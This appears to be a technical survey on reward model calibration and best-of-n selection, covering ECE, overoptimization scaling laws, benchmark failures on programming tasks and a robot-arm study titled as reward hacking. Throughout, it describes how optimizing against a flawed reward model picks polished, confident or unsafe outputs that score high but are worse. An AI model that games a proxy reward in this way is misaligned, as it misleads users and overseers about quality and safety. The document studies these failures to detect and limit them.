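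Bai and colleagues' reward model got three comparisons badly wrong in a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, and the worse one was thorough, sophisticated and misleading. In the worst case, a question about US presidential elections, one response said it didn't know and suggested a web search, while the other gave a polished explanation with false details, such as a total of 270 electors instead of 538. The reward model scored the false explanation much higher. The raters' preference for confident answers may have caused this, but Bai and colleagues point out that people had written the false explanation, whereas the reward model had been trained only on text from language models.

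### Why a test on random pairs can miss errors in the winner

A reward model can predict preferences perfectly on random pairs of responses and still overrate the response that best-of-n selects. Suppose that, on one prompt, 50% of the base policy's responses score 0, 40% score 1 and 10% score 2. The preference rates below are invented.

| Pair | Share of random pairs | Predicted chance for the higher score | Actual chance |
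|---|---|---|---|
| 1 against 0 | 40% | 73% | 80% |
| 2 against 1 | 8% | 73% | 40% |
| 2 against 0 | 10% | 88% | 88% |
| Equal scores | 42% | 50% | 50% |

The reward model is wrong about the pairs in the first two rows, but calibration is measured on both rows together because they have the same predicted probability. Their average preference rate is (40 × 0.80 + 8 × 0.40)/48, or 73%, exactly as predicted. The ECE on random pairs is zero.

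With n = 64, the winner almost always has a score of 2. Its predicted win rate against a random response is

$$0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.73 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.78,$$

but raters prefer a response with a score of 1 to the winner 60% of the time, so the actual win rate is

$$0.5 \times 0.88 + 0.4 \times 0.40 + 0.1 \times 0.50 = 0.65.$$

A response with a score of 1 would have a win rate of 66%, so selection has gone slightly too far and has also made the prediction too optimistic.

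The error appears because calibration groups pairs by the difference between their scores, while selection favours pairs that include a high score. Among random pairs with a difference of 1, only one in six includes a response that scores 2. When we compare winners with random responses, nearly all of these pairs do. In the previous section's terms, the density ratio varies among pairs with the same predicted probability, so the covariance term needn't be zero. The prediction would hold for winners if it were right for every combination of two scores on the prompt, which is a much stronger requirement than calibration.

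Thies, Bengs and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Preference Learning*, prove that a model's pairwise predictions can be calibrated while its predictions of which response ranks first are not, and that the reverse is also possible. In one of their examples, three responses are equally good, so each of the six orders occurs a sixth of the time. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to the order 1–2–3, 1/3 to 3–2–1, and 1/12 to each of the others. It correctly predicts 50% for every pair, but it gives response 2 only a 1/6 chance of ranking first, when the true chance is 1/3.

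A Bradley–Terry reward model couldn't make these exact predictions, because predicting 50% for every pair means giving all the responses equal scores, and therefore equal chances of coming first. But Thies and colleagues show that even for the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry to more than two responses, pairwise calibration doesn't guarantee calibrated rankings.

An engineer could test this directly by running best-of-n on 1,000 prompts, asking a rater to compare each winner with a random response from the same policy, and comparing the observed win rate with the reward model's average prediction. With one comparison per prompt, the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points, small enough to detect the 13-point gap in the example. The test would measure the average gap over the prompts, so errors on different prompts could still cancel.

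### How to calculate ECE for comparisons

Comparison datasets make it easy to calculate ECE wrongly. They usually store the preferred response first, which makes it natural to compare the predicted probability of that response with the outcome, even though the outcome is then always 1.

Suppose a reward model gives one response an 80% chance of being preferred in each of ten pairs, and the rater chooses that response in eight of them. The reward model is perfectly calibrated on these pairs. It gave the response the rater chose a probability of 0.8 in eight pairs and 0.2 in two. If the ECE is computed from these probabilities with every outcome counted as 1, the bin gaps are 0.2 and 0.8, and the ECE is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32.

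Shen and colleagues avoid this by entering every pair twice, once in each order, with an outcome of 1 when the preferred response comes first and 0 when it comes second. Ten entries now have a predicted probability of 0.8, and eight of them have an outcome of 1, so the gap is zero. The ten entries at 0.2 also have no gap. An older method takes the larger of the two predicted probabilities and counts how often the rater chose that response. According to Shen and colleagues, both methods give the same overall ECE, but theirs covers the whole range from 0 to 1.

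Under both methods, a reward model that gives every pair a 50% chance has an ECE of zero, like the constant score in the first section.

### Measurements from 2022 to 2024

Bai and colleagues grouped test pairs by score difference and compared reward models' accuracy in each group with the Bradley–Terry prediction. The reward model trained only on helpfulness comparisons matched the prediction very closely. One trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness was slightly underconfident, meaning raters agreed with it somewhat more often than it predicted.

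Bai and colleagues concluded that a policy with higher scores should win comparisons at a predictable rate, but they limited this claim to responses like those in the training data and to scores within the range they had tested. They also warned that reward models become less calibrated at higher scores. Part of their evidence was that accuracy falls when both responses in a pair score above a threshold, and falls further as the threshold rises. That alone doesn't show miscalibration, because two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and a calibrated reward model should be right only 55% of the time when the scores differ by 0.2. Bai and colleagues also mention this effect.

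Another of their experiments is better evidence of a growing prediction gap. They split the comparison data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of them to train a policy. The two models gave the policy similar scores until roughly 150,000 training samples. After that, the one used to train the policy gave it higher scores than the other did. The true gap may be larger than this difference, because reward models trained on similar data can have the same errors.

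In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) tested what happens to a reward model when prompts or responses change. They used one openly available reward model and a dataset of English summaries. They translated the prompts (the texts to summarise), the responses or both into French, Spanish and German, then averaged the results over the three languages.

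| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 0.145 |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 0.108 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 0.200 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 0.198 |

Translating the responses worsened the reward model's results far more than translating the prompts did. This matters because best-of-n keeps the prompt fixed and changes which responses appear, although translation changes responses in a different way. The ECE was already 0.145 without any shift.

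LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words in the responses at random. When they made a few changes, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. When they made many, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on the original responses. This had little practical value because the reward model could no longer rate the responses accurately. LeVine and colleagues doubt whether the original preference labels still apply to such garbled text.

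They tried to detect unfamiliar examples with an energy score, which is low when either response has a high score:

$$-\log\left(e^{S_1} + e^{S_2}\right).$$

If we pick one pair with translated responses and one without, the energy score tells them apart 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. It may not work as well for other reward models, because it depends on the absolute level of the scores, which pairwise training does not determine. For example, adding 10 to both scores lowers the energy by 10 without changing any predicted preference.

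To study the effect of wrong labels, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model on UltraFeedback, a dataset of comparisons, and tested it on RewardBench, a benchmark where each prompt has a better and a worse response. Randomly flipping 30% of the training labels lowered the ECE from 0.183 to 0.086. With the flipped labels, the reward model kept about 94% of its original accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback.

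To see why noisier labels can lower ECE, suppose raters prefer a response with probability p. After 30% of the labels have been flipped, the training data contain that preference with probability

$$0.7p + 0.3(1-p) = 0.3 + 0.4p.$$

The best prediction for such data is therefore between 30% and 70%, or a score difference of at most 0.85. If the original reward model was overconfident on RewardBench, as the result suggests, the noise happened to correct this by pulling its predictions towards 50%. The same noise would have made a calibrated model underconfident, so the lower ECE doesn't mean that the reward model learned more about quality from the noisy labels.

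### Measurements from 2026

Some newer reward models have a lower ECE, but the tests differ too much for a direct comparison with the older results. *RewardUQ* tested four ways of adding uncertainty estimates to a reward model, starting from Qwen3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork reward models with up to 8 billion. It used three training datasets with about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons each. On RewardBench, the ECE was usually below 0.10.

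These models had an advantage because their training settings were chosen with a preference for an ECE of at most 0.05 on held-out UltraFeedback data. Even so, their ECE on a different benchmark could be up to about twice that limit. The smaller models predicted probabilities close to 50% for most pairs and were slightly overconfident when their predictions were well away from 50%.

Thies and colleagues measured how well reward models predict the best of four responses. They used RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark in which one of the four is correct, and left out its category of questions with several correct answers. In the Plackett–Luce model, the chance that response i comes first is

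$$\frac{e^{S_i}}{e^{S_1} + e^{S_2} + e^{S_3} + e^{S_4}}.$$

The formula in the paper's appendix has no exponentials, so it matches this one only if its scores are already exponentiated. They pooled the predictions for all four responses to every prompt and sorted them into ten equal-width bins.

Thies and colleagues found that better-calibrated reward models tended to be more accurate, but the correlation was imperfect. It was strongest for safety and for detecting off-topic answers, and weakest for mathematics and for following precise instructions. They suggest that quality is more gradual in safety and off-topic detection, while a small error in a calculation can make the whole answer wrong. If this is right, a moderately high score is least informative for mathematics and precise instructions, where success is most clearly defined.

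Choosing the best of four responses is closer to best-of-n selection than judging random pairs is, but the benchmark uses a fixed set of responses rather than independent samples from one base policy. It also doesn't show what happens with 64 or 1,000 candidates.

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) gives scores an absolute meaning by predicting ratings. Its calibration test on RewardBench grouped these ratings into bad, normal and good, and compared them with labels that GPT-4o and people had checked.

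| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B (baseline) | 69.6% | 0.267 |
| Rating-based reward model, 32B | 81.0% | 0.106 |
| The same with an additional tuning method | 90.9% | 0.052 |

The best of these models has both high accuracy and low calibration error, so the large errors in some older measurements aren't inevitable. But three broad categories are too coarse to check winners' scores. With n = 64, most winners might belong in the "good" category, and the test wouldn't show whether the reward model overrates the highest-scoring responses within it.

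An ECE of 0.05 for ratings can't be compared directly with 0.05 for pairs or for the best of four, because each test defines the outcome differently. Benchmark labels may also be more clear-cut than raters' choices. If raters agree on a type of comparison only 75% of the time, a reward model that correctly predicts 75% will look underconfident on a benchmark where the better response always wins. All three papers measure calibration on fixed benchmark responses, so their results don't show how far one can trust the winning response's score when the candidates come from a current policy.

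### Two other meanings of calibration

Researchers also use "calibration" for two properties that don't make a winner's score match its true reward. *InfAlign* (2024), a paper on training language models for use with procedures such as best-of-n, replaces each score with the response's rank under the base policy (the rank u from the third section).

This conversion cancels the free constant and gives every prompt the same scale. It needs samples from the base policy but no labels, so it can't show whether the reward model is right. If a reward model gave its highest scores to the worst answers, their ranks would still be close to 1. With 16 candidates, the rank of the highest-scoring one averages 16/17, or 0.94, regardless of its quality. A rank-based score is calibrated in the sense of the first section only if the response curve is Q(u) = u.

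*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) is about how well the confidence a language model expresses matches its accuracy. If a reward model favours confidently worded answers, RLHF can train the language model to sound more certain than its accuracy justifies.

The same bias can distort selection. Suppose half of the wrong answers to a question sound confident and half sound hesitant, and the reward model scores the confident ones higher. Best-of-n then picks confident wrong answers more often than hesitant ones, so a user who relies on tone to spot mistakes will miss more of them.

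## What happened when real reward models were used for selection?

Best-of-n with a real reward model usually returns better responses than no selection, but in a few cases, mostly on programming tasks, it has clearly made them worse. To detect this, researchers need the true reward of the selected responses, which is expensive to measure. Some have used a second reward model in place of human judgement, which makes it practical to test n in the thousands. Others have used tasks with checkable answers, where the true reward is more reliable, but they have tested only 32 or 256 candidates per prompt.

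### A reward model as the gold standard

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) treated the score of a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then ran best-of-n with the smaller models and checked the gold scores of the selected responses.

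As n grew, the winner's average gold score rose and later fell. Gao and colleagues fitted it with the formula

$$R = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\log n - \tfrac{n-1}{n}}.$$

R is the winner's average gold score minus the base policy's average, and d is the square root of the KL divergence between best-of-n and the base policy. The constants α and β differ between reward models.

The gain is highest at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Past the peak, the gain falls gradually as n increases because d grows slowly with n. If the best d is 2, the best n is about 147. Doubling n from there reduces the gain by less than 1%, and at n = 10,000 about four-fifths of the peak gain remains.

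Gao and colleagues chose the formula using results up to n = 1,000, then successfully tested its predictions up to n = 60,000. The formula can't hold for every n, because its value falls without limit as n grows, while the true result of best-of-n approaches the response curve's value at the top rank.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores declined less. With fewer than about 2,000 training comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. A base policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but the gold scores of both peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

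Gao and colleagues also measured the gap between the winner's predicted score and its gold score. They shifted each small model's scores so that the base policy's average was zero, and rescaled them to fit the gold model's preferences on a validation set. The winner's predicted score still kept rising, roughly in proportion to d, while its gold score levelled off and fell. A single scale factor fitted to ordinary pairs of responses therefore doesn't correct the scores of winners.

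Independent normal noise can't explain the decline, because it never makes the response curve fall (see the fourth section). Gao and colleagues suspect that selection finds responses unlike the training data. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better and keep rewarding length after it stops helping. They didn't test this explanation directly.

The main weakness of the design is the gold model. If it shares a fault with the small models, such as overrating confident answers, selection raises both scores and the experiment does not detect the harm. Gao and colleagues mention such correlations as a reason the results may not transfer to human judgement. They also point out that human labels can differ from what people want, a source of error that their design leaves out.

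#### How much does more training data help?

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) repeated the design with newer models. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and the reward models they trained had 0.6 to 4 billion. They tested the reward models on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 responses per prompt, and recorded the highest average gold reward each one reached at any n they tried.

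This best result improved very slowly with the number of training comparisons, M. For the smallest reward models, a curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2% of the variation between ten training runs, a curve based on $\log M$ explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained only 57.1%. If the $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve continues to hold, raising M from 300,000 to 150 million would improve the result only about three-quarters as much as raising it from 600 to 300,000, although both are 500-fold increases.

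Aouad and colleagues offer a theoretical reason. M comparisons can include at most 2M different responses. If true rewards are independent normal draws, the labels give no information about any other response. No selection method can then do better, on average, than picking the best of those 2M responses, whose expected reward exceeds the mean by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log 2M}$, where σ is the standard deviation of the rewards.

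The experiment doesn't confirm this mechanism, because the reward models had to judge new responses to new prompts. The theory represents such generalisation only by a parameter for how many of the possible responses suit a given prompt. Aouad and colleagues also increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of more comparisons from the benefit of more varied comparisons.

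### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers, so they didn't need a synthetic gold standard. Their data came from PPE, a public benchmark with 32 responses to each prompt from four language models. It covers mathematics (MATH), science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice questions across many subjects (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions with verifiable requirements (IFEval). Each task has just over 500 prompts. Thirteen learned reward models scored the responses, which gives 65 pairings of task and reward model.

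For each pairing, Gui and colleagues compared the accuracy of the four highest-scoring responses with the accuracy of all 32. They call the difference the tail excess, and it is negative if the top four are less accurate than average. It was positive or zero in 59 pairings and negative in six, all on MBPP+.

In the table, ranking accuracy is how often a right response scores higher than a wrong one to the same prompt. The last column is the fall in accuracy from the best n to n = 32.

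| Reward model on MBPP+ | Ranking accuracy | Tail excess (points) | Best n | Loss by n = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eurus-RM-7B | 0.537 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.514 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.464 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.477 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |
| Starling-7B | 0.387 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.452 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |

Only Eurus-RM-7B showed a statistically clear peak in accuracy followed by a fall. Its accuracy was highest at n = 2 and 5.9 percentage points lower at n = 32, with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 10.0 points. Skywork-Llama-8B showed the same pattern, but its drop could be due to chance.

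With the other four reward models, best-of-n gave lower accuracy at every n above 1 than no selection (n = 1). The evidence is strong for Starling-7B, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron-340B, and weaker for InternLM2-1.8B. Drawing fewer candidates could fix the problem with Eurus-RM-7B, but a reward model that lowers accuracy even with two candidates needs replacing. Nemotron-340B lowered accuracy even though it is by far the largest model in the table.

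A short calculation shows why ranking accuracy separates the two patterns. Suppose a share p of the responses to a prompt are right, and the reward model's ranking accuracy is A. Two random candidates include one right and one wrong response with probability 2p(1 − p). In that case, best-of-2 returns the right one with probability A, while a random choice would do so half the time. The gain from best-of-2 is therefore

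$$V(2) - V(1) = 2p(1-p)\left(A - \tfrac12\right),$$

which is positive only if A is above one half. The two reward models in the table with a ranking accuracy above 0.5 peak at n = 2, and the four below 0.5 peak at n = 1. (The match didn't have to be exact, because the formula holds for each prompt separately.) None of the six failures was hidden at the top of an otherwise good ranking. An ordinary accuracy test on MBPP+ would have raised doubts about all of them.

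The results also depended on the base policy, the language model that had written the programs. With Eurus-RM-7B, the tail excess was +13.0 points for programs from Llama-3-8B but −12.7 points for those from Claude 3 Haiku. The loss by n = 32 was 1.1 points with Llama-3-8B and 17.8 with Claude 3 Haiku. The tail excess of the other five reward models also changed sign between base policies, so one can't call a reward model safe for a task without specifying the base policy.

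Gui and colleagues compared wrong programs near the top of the rankings with other wrong programs. The highly ranked ones were typically about 13% longer, slightly more likely to be valid Python, and more likely to come with an explanation outside the code, but less likely to include examples or tests. They thus tended to look more polished, but the comparison doesn't show that the polish caused their high scores.

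For comparison, Gui and colleagues also tested a crude scoring rule based on length, which had a negative tail excess on all five tasks. Their method can therefore detect failures outside programming, which makes it more convincing that the learned reward models had none there.

These results are reassuring for n up to 32, but not for much larger samples. Having only 32 responses per prompt is too few to show what happens in the top 1% of the ranking. All 13 reward models date from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. The results also may not carry over to essays or advice, because every task has answers that a program can check.

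### A failure that depended on the input format

In a second experiment, Gui and colleagues tested larger samples. The language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 answers to each of 500 competition problems (MATH-500) and 1,319 school-level problems (GSM8K). Each of four reward models scored every answer twice, once with the question and once without it.

When the reward models were given the question, best-of-n accuracy showed no statistically clear decline with any of them on either set of problems up to n = 256. Without the question, accuracy showed a statistically clear decline with one model, Tulu-3 8B, peaking at n = 4 on MATH-500 and then falling by 6.0 points.

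The missing question is the obvious explanation, but the answer-only format also put the answer in the wrong role. A reward model's input is formatted with a chat template, which marks each message as coming from the user or the assistant. Gui and colleagues had entered the bare answer as the user's message instead of the assistant's.

They therefore added two controls that kept the answer in the assistant's role. One replaced the question with a note that it had been omitted, and the other paired each answer with a different question.

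| Input to Tulu-3 8B | Ranking accuracy | Excess in the top 1% (points) | Best n tested | Loss by n = 256 (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.741 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (−1.2 to 2.2) |
| Answer alone, as the user's message | 0.581 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 (3.2 to 8.8) |
| Note in place of the question | 0.698 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (−0.7 to 2.3) |
| Wrong question | 0.613 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (−1.4 to 3.4) |

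With the roles intact, the decline was too small to distinguish from chance, even though the reward model's input still lacked the right question. The missing question alone therefore can't explain the failure. The change of role probably contributed, but no condition changed the role while keeping the question, so the experiment doesn't show whether changing the role alone would have caused the failure.

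This case resembles the hidden fault in the third section more closely than the MBPP+ failures do. Ranking accuracy was only slightly lower for the bare answer (0.581) than for the wrong question (0.613), but the top 1% of responses was worse than average for the bare answer and better than average for the wrong question. Since 0.581 is above one half, we can correctly infer from it that best-of-2 helps, but we can't infer what happens at n = 256.

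The highest-scoring bare answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer in a box, so a preference for length alone doesn't explain their scores. The other reward models performed better. For example, the ranking accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter Skywork model fell only from 0.812 to 0.799 without the question, and its best-of-n accuracy was highest at n = 256.

### Which measurements predict a bad selection?

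Gui and colleagues also asked whether a test on one set of prompts can predict where a limit on n will help on another. For each of the 65 pairings, they split the prompts in half, chose a limit on one half and checked it on the other, then swapped the halves, which gave 130 cases. The chosen limit clearly improved accuracy in nine of them, eight on MBPP+ and one on GPQA.

They compared predictors by AUC, which here is the chance that a predictor assigns a higher risk to a random case where the limit helped than to a random case where it didn't. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

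| Predictor | AUC | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Tail excess | 0.983 | 0.954 to 0.998 |
| Ranking accuracy | 0.972 | 0.927 to 0.995 |
| Spread of the highest scores | 0.355 | 0.133 to 0.589 |

The first two predictors did not differ significantly, since the interval for their difference (−0.003 to 0.042) includes zero. The spread of the highest scores, which needs no labels, predicted no better than guessing.

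High AUCs are fairly easy to reach here. Judging from the counts alone, a rule that only checks whether the task is MBPP+ would have an AUC of about 0.87. Nine positive cases, nearly all from one task, are too few to show which measurement would work best on new tasks. The tail excess does have one practical advantage over ranking accuracy, because it relates directly to a particular range of n. The top eighth of the ranking matters most when n is around 8.

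#### Reward models with similar accuracy

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, found a weaker link between accuracy and results. They trained ten reward models from the same language model, each with a different share of its preference labels flipped at random. Each model served as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they compared the gain in gold reward from optimizing for the other model with the gain from optimizing for the gold model itself.

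Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with this measure for best-of-n, and 0.61 for reinforcement learning. But reward models with similar accuracy could give quite different results. This is consistent with the high AUC of ranking accuracy on PPE, because the failing reward models there ranked programs at about chance level or worse, which is easy to detect. It is harder to choose between two reward models that are both fairly accurate.

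A reward model's accuracy on a test predicts its best-of-n performance better when the test covers the same kind of task. For best-of-n on mathematics, Wen and colleagues found a correlation of 0.61 with accuracy on mathematics, but only 0.24 to 0.34 with accuracy on chat, code or safety. Taking the test responses from the same language model as the candidates didn't consistently improve the prediction, but using more responses per prompt did, even with the same total number of labels.

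The quality of the test responses mattered more than their source. The best predictor of best-of-n performance was accuracy on pairs of a middling and a poor response, while for reinforcement learning it was accuracy on pairs of a very good and a middling one. Wen and colleagues attribute the difference to the strength of the optimization, since reinforcement learning moved the policy further towards high rewards. If they are right, the best test for best-of-n should also shift towards better responses as n grows.

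The ten reward models in this study differed only in their random label errors. Reward models from different developers also differ in their training data and the kinds of mistakes they make, so the correlations may be different for them. Gui and colleagues cite RewardBench 2 as a benchmark that connects accuracy across several skills with performance in best-of-n and RLHF.

### Choosing actions for a robot

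Robots can use best-of-n at every decision, which introduces the problems of planning. In *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a policy that turns camera images and written instructions into the movements of a simulated robot arm. At each decision, the policy proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A physics simulator predicted the next five control steps for each one, and a formula scored the predictions for progress and safety. The robot then carried out the highest-scoring sequence.

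The experiment's advantage is that Khattar and colleagues controlled the errors in the predictions and could compare each score with the one from an accurate simulator. They introduced three kinds of error: random noise of about 10 centimetres in the positions of objects, an arm that responded too weakly to commands, and an arm that responded too strongly. The scoring system wasn't a learned reward model, so the experiment doesn't show how often real reward models fail on robots.

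They ran 60 tasks ten times each. Without selection, the robot completed 43.8% of the runs safely and broke a safety rule in 10.3%.

| Simulator used for scoring, n = 75 | Safe completion | Runs with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| Noisy object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| Arm too weak | 48.7% | 7.8% |
| Arm too strong | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty simulator still helped a little, but most of the improvement in safety disappeared. The gap between predicted and true reward was largest with noisy positions, where the selected actions had a mean predicted reward of 0.190 and a mean true reward of 0.020.

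Performance did get worse on some groups of tasks as n grew. In the hardest tasks involving simulated human hands, with an arm that was too strong, safe completion fell from 82% at n = 30 to 70% at n = 75, and violations rose from 10% to 18%. Safe completion fell similarly in a larger set of runs, from 77% to 64%. However, Khattar and colleagues picked out these groups after seeing the results, so some of the declines may be chance. The predicted reward on these hand tasks also fell between n = 30 and n = 75, so they don't show the usual pattern of a rising score and a falling true reward.

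That pattern was clearer in a task with a frying pan and noisy object positions. As n increased from 5 to 75, the mean predicted reward of the selected actions rose from 0.119 to 0.196, while their true reward fell from 0.004 to −0.001. The robot almost never completed this task, although it succeeded every time with the accurate simulator and enough candidates.

Khattar and colleagues then looked for unsafe actions that the faulty simulator had predicted to be safe. Using saved decisions from the runs with noisy positions, they discarded every candidate with a predicted violation and picked the remaining one with the best progress score. This rule led to an unsafe action in 95 decisions when there were five candidates and in 161 when there were 75.

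Part of this increase may come from how decisions were counted. The count excludes decisions where every candidate had a predicted violation, and there were 268 of these with five candidates and none with 75. But missed violations also rose in the runs with a faulty arm, where this problem doesn't arise. Between n = 5 and n = 75, they rose from 17 to 50 with the weak arm and from 16 to 42 with the strong one. A stricter safety rule based on the same predictions would not have caught these violations, because the simulator had predicted no violation for any of the actions involved.

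## Does recalibration help, and what else limits the damage?

Recalibration makes a reward model's scores more believable, but it usually doesn't change which response best-of-n picks. Gui and colleagues point out that a strictly increasing recalibration doesn't change the true reward obtained at any n. No such correction could have prevented the 16.5-point drop in accuracy that the reward model Starling-7B caused on the programming task MBPP+.

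Other remedies change the scoring or the selection rule. Each of them addresses one or more of these errors:

- calibration error, where the average true reward at a score differs from the score;
- variation among items that have the same score but different true rewards;
- shift, where selection or planning moves away from the data on which engineers measured the errors.

### Decisions that depend on the size of a score

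Recalibration matters when a system uses scores for something other than ranking responses to one prompt. An example is dividing a sampling budget among prompts. Park and colleagues use a process reward model to estimate the probability r that one attempt at a problem succeeds. If the system wants at least one correct attempt with probability C, and attempts are independent, it needs

$$n = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-r)}$$

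attempts, rounded up and limited to some maximum. For C = 0.95 and r = 0.3, that is nine attempts. If the reward model overestimates r as 0.6, the system makes only four attempts, and the chance that at least one is correct falls to 76%. Even nine attempts guarantee only that a correct answer is probably in the sample, not that the reward model will pick it.

A threshold also depends on the size of the scores. In the second section's normal example, the winner of best-of-16 has an average raw score of 2.50 but is worth 1.25. A system meant to show only answers worth at least 2 would show too many if it compared raw scores with that threshold. An engineer could halve the scores or raise the threshold to 4, with the same effect.

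When step scores are added or multiplied, even a strictly increasing recalibration can change which solution wins. Suppose two solutions have two steps each, and each step's score is the predicted probability that the step is correct, given that the earlier steps are correct. The reward model is overconfident, and the right correction replaces the odds of each score with their square root. A score of 0.80, with odds of 4 to 1, becomes 0.67, with odds of 2 to 1.

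| Solution | First step | Second step | Average | Product | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, raw | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| B, raw | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.795 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| A, recalibrated | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.67 |
| B, recalibrated | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The system chooses solution A using raw scores and B using recalibrated ones, whether it averages or multiplies the step scores. If the corrected probabilities are right for these steps, B is the better choice, since it is correct 50% of the time and A only 44%. A system that uses only the lowest step score would still choose A, because the correction doesn't change the order of single scores. It can change the order of sums, so a planner that adds up predicted rewards can also change its plan.

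The same problem arises when a system combines several reward models. Suppose one model scores two responses 0.9 and 0.6, and a second scores them 0.4 and 0.6. The first response has the higher total, 1.3 to 1.2. If the first model is overconfident and its scores should be 0.7 and 0.55, the second response has the higher total, 1.15 to 1.1.

Finally, recalibration can make the estimate of the winner's reward accurate on average. A correction fitted to ordinary responses may not be enough, as the second section's example with prompts A and B showed. An engineer can instead run best-of-n on many prompts, label the winners and fit the correction to them. In that example, best-of-16 winners with a score of 0.8 would get a corrected score of 0.63, which is right on average. The correction would still be wrong on each prompt separately, and the engineer would need to refit it for a different n.

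### Three ways to recalibrate

Qiao and colleagues tested three standard corrections on process reward models. All three adjust each score without using the response itself, so they address calibration error but can't separate good and bad items that have the same score.

Temperature scaling fits a single number T. If p is the raw score, the corrected score is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z/T}}, \qquad z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

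Setting T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, and setting it below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5. The square-root correction in the table above is temperature scaling with T = 2. Temperature scaling needs few labels because it fits only one number, but it can't change a score of 0.5, even if items with that score succeed only 30% of the time.

Isotonic regression fits the non-decreasing function that comes closest to the observed true rewards. Where the average true reward falls as the score rises, isotonic regression merges neighbouring scores and replaces them with the average true reward across the merged group. Histogram binning divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the average true reward in its bin. A higher bin can have a lower average, so histogram binning can reverse the order of two scores.

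Neither of these corrections has to be strictly increasing, so both can change which response wins. In the fourth section's example, a response's true reward equals its rank up to 0.99, but the top 1% have a true reward of only 0.5. If the scores equal the ranks, best-of-256 gets an average true reward of 0.54. Isotonic regression with enough labels gives roughly the top tenth of the responses the same score, 0.90, because it keeps merging downward until the group's average is no longer below the next score. Best-of-256 then picks among these responses at random, which raises its average true reward to 0.90. The benefit disappears if the system breaks ties by raw score.

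Histogram binning with ten equal bins gives the same result here. With 100 bins, the faulty top 1% gets its own bin and a corrected score of 0.5, so best-of-256 avoids it and obtains 0.98. But at 100 labels per bin, this would take 10,000 labels. A correction fitted to many prompts also works only if the fault occurs at the same scores on every prompt.

#### Results on process reward models

Qiao and colleagues trained a process reward model on 80% of a dataset of visual reasoning problems and fitted the three corrections to the remaining 20%. They used the language model InternVL3-8B both to label the calibration data and to write the solutions they later tested. For each problem, best-of-16 picked the solution with the highest average step score. The table gives averages over four benchmarks and includes quantile regression, a method from Park and colleagues that retrains part of the reward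 model.

| Process reward model | ECE | Best-of-16 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No correction, trained on all the data | 0.257 | 55.0% |
| Temperature scaling | 0.290 | 54.5% |
| Isotonic regression | 0.280 | 55.1% |
| Histogram binning | 0.297 | 54.4% |
| Quantile regression | 0.187 | 56.0% |

Without any selection, the language model's accuracy was 51.8%. The uncorrected model had more training data, so the comparison with it isn't exact, but the three simple corrections didn't solve the problem, because an ECE near 0.3 is very large.

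Distribution shift is a likely reason. The language model was the same, but the problems used for calibration came from the training dataset and the test problems came from other benchmarks. If a score of 0.8 corresponds to a 75% success rate on the calibration set and 45% on the test set, the fitted correction will overestimate success on the test set by 30 percentage points at that score.

Quantile regression can do better because it changes how the reward model processes a partial solution, so it can give different scores to solutions that previously shared one. It predicts, for instance, a value that the true success probability falls below only 10% of the time. Training for this value penalises an overestimate nine times as heavily as an equally large underestimate. Using this low value to set the sampling budget makes the system draw more attempts when the reward model's estimate is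 uncertain. For all four correction methods, accuracy was 0.2 to 0.5 points lower with such variable budgets of up to 16 attempts than with a fixed 16.

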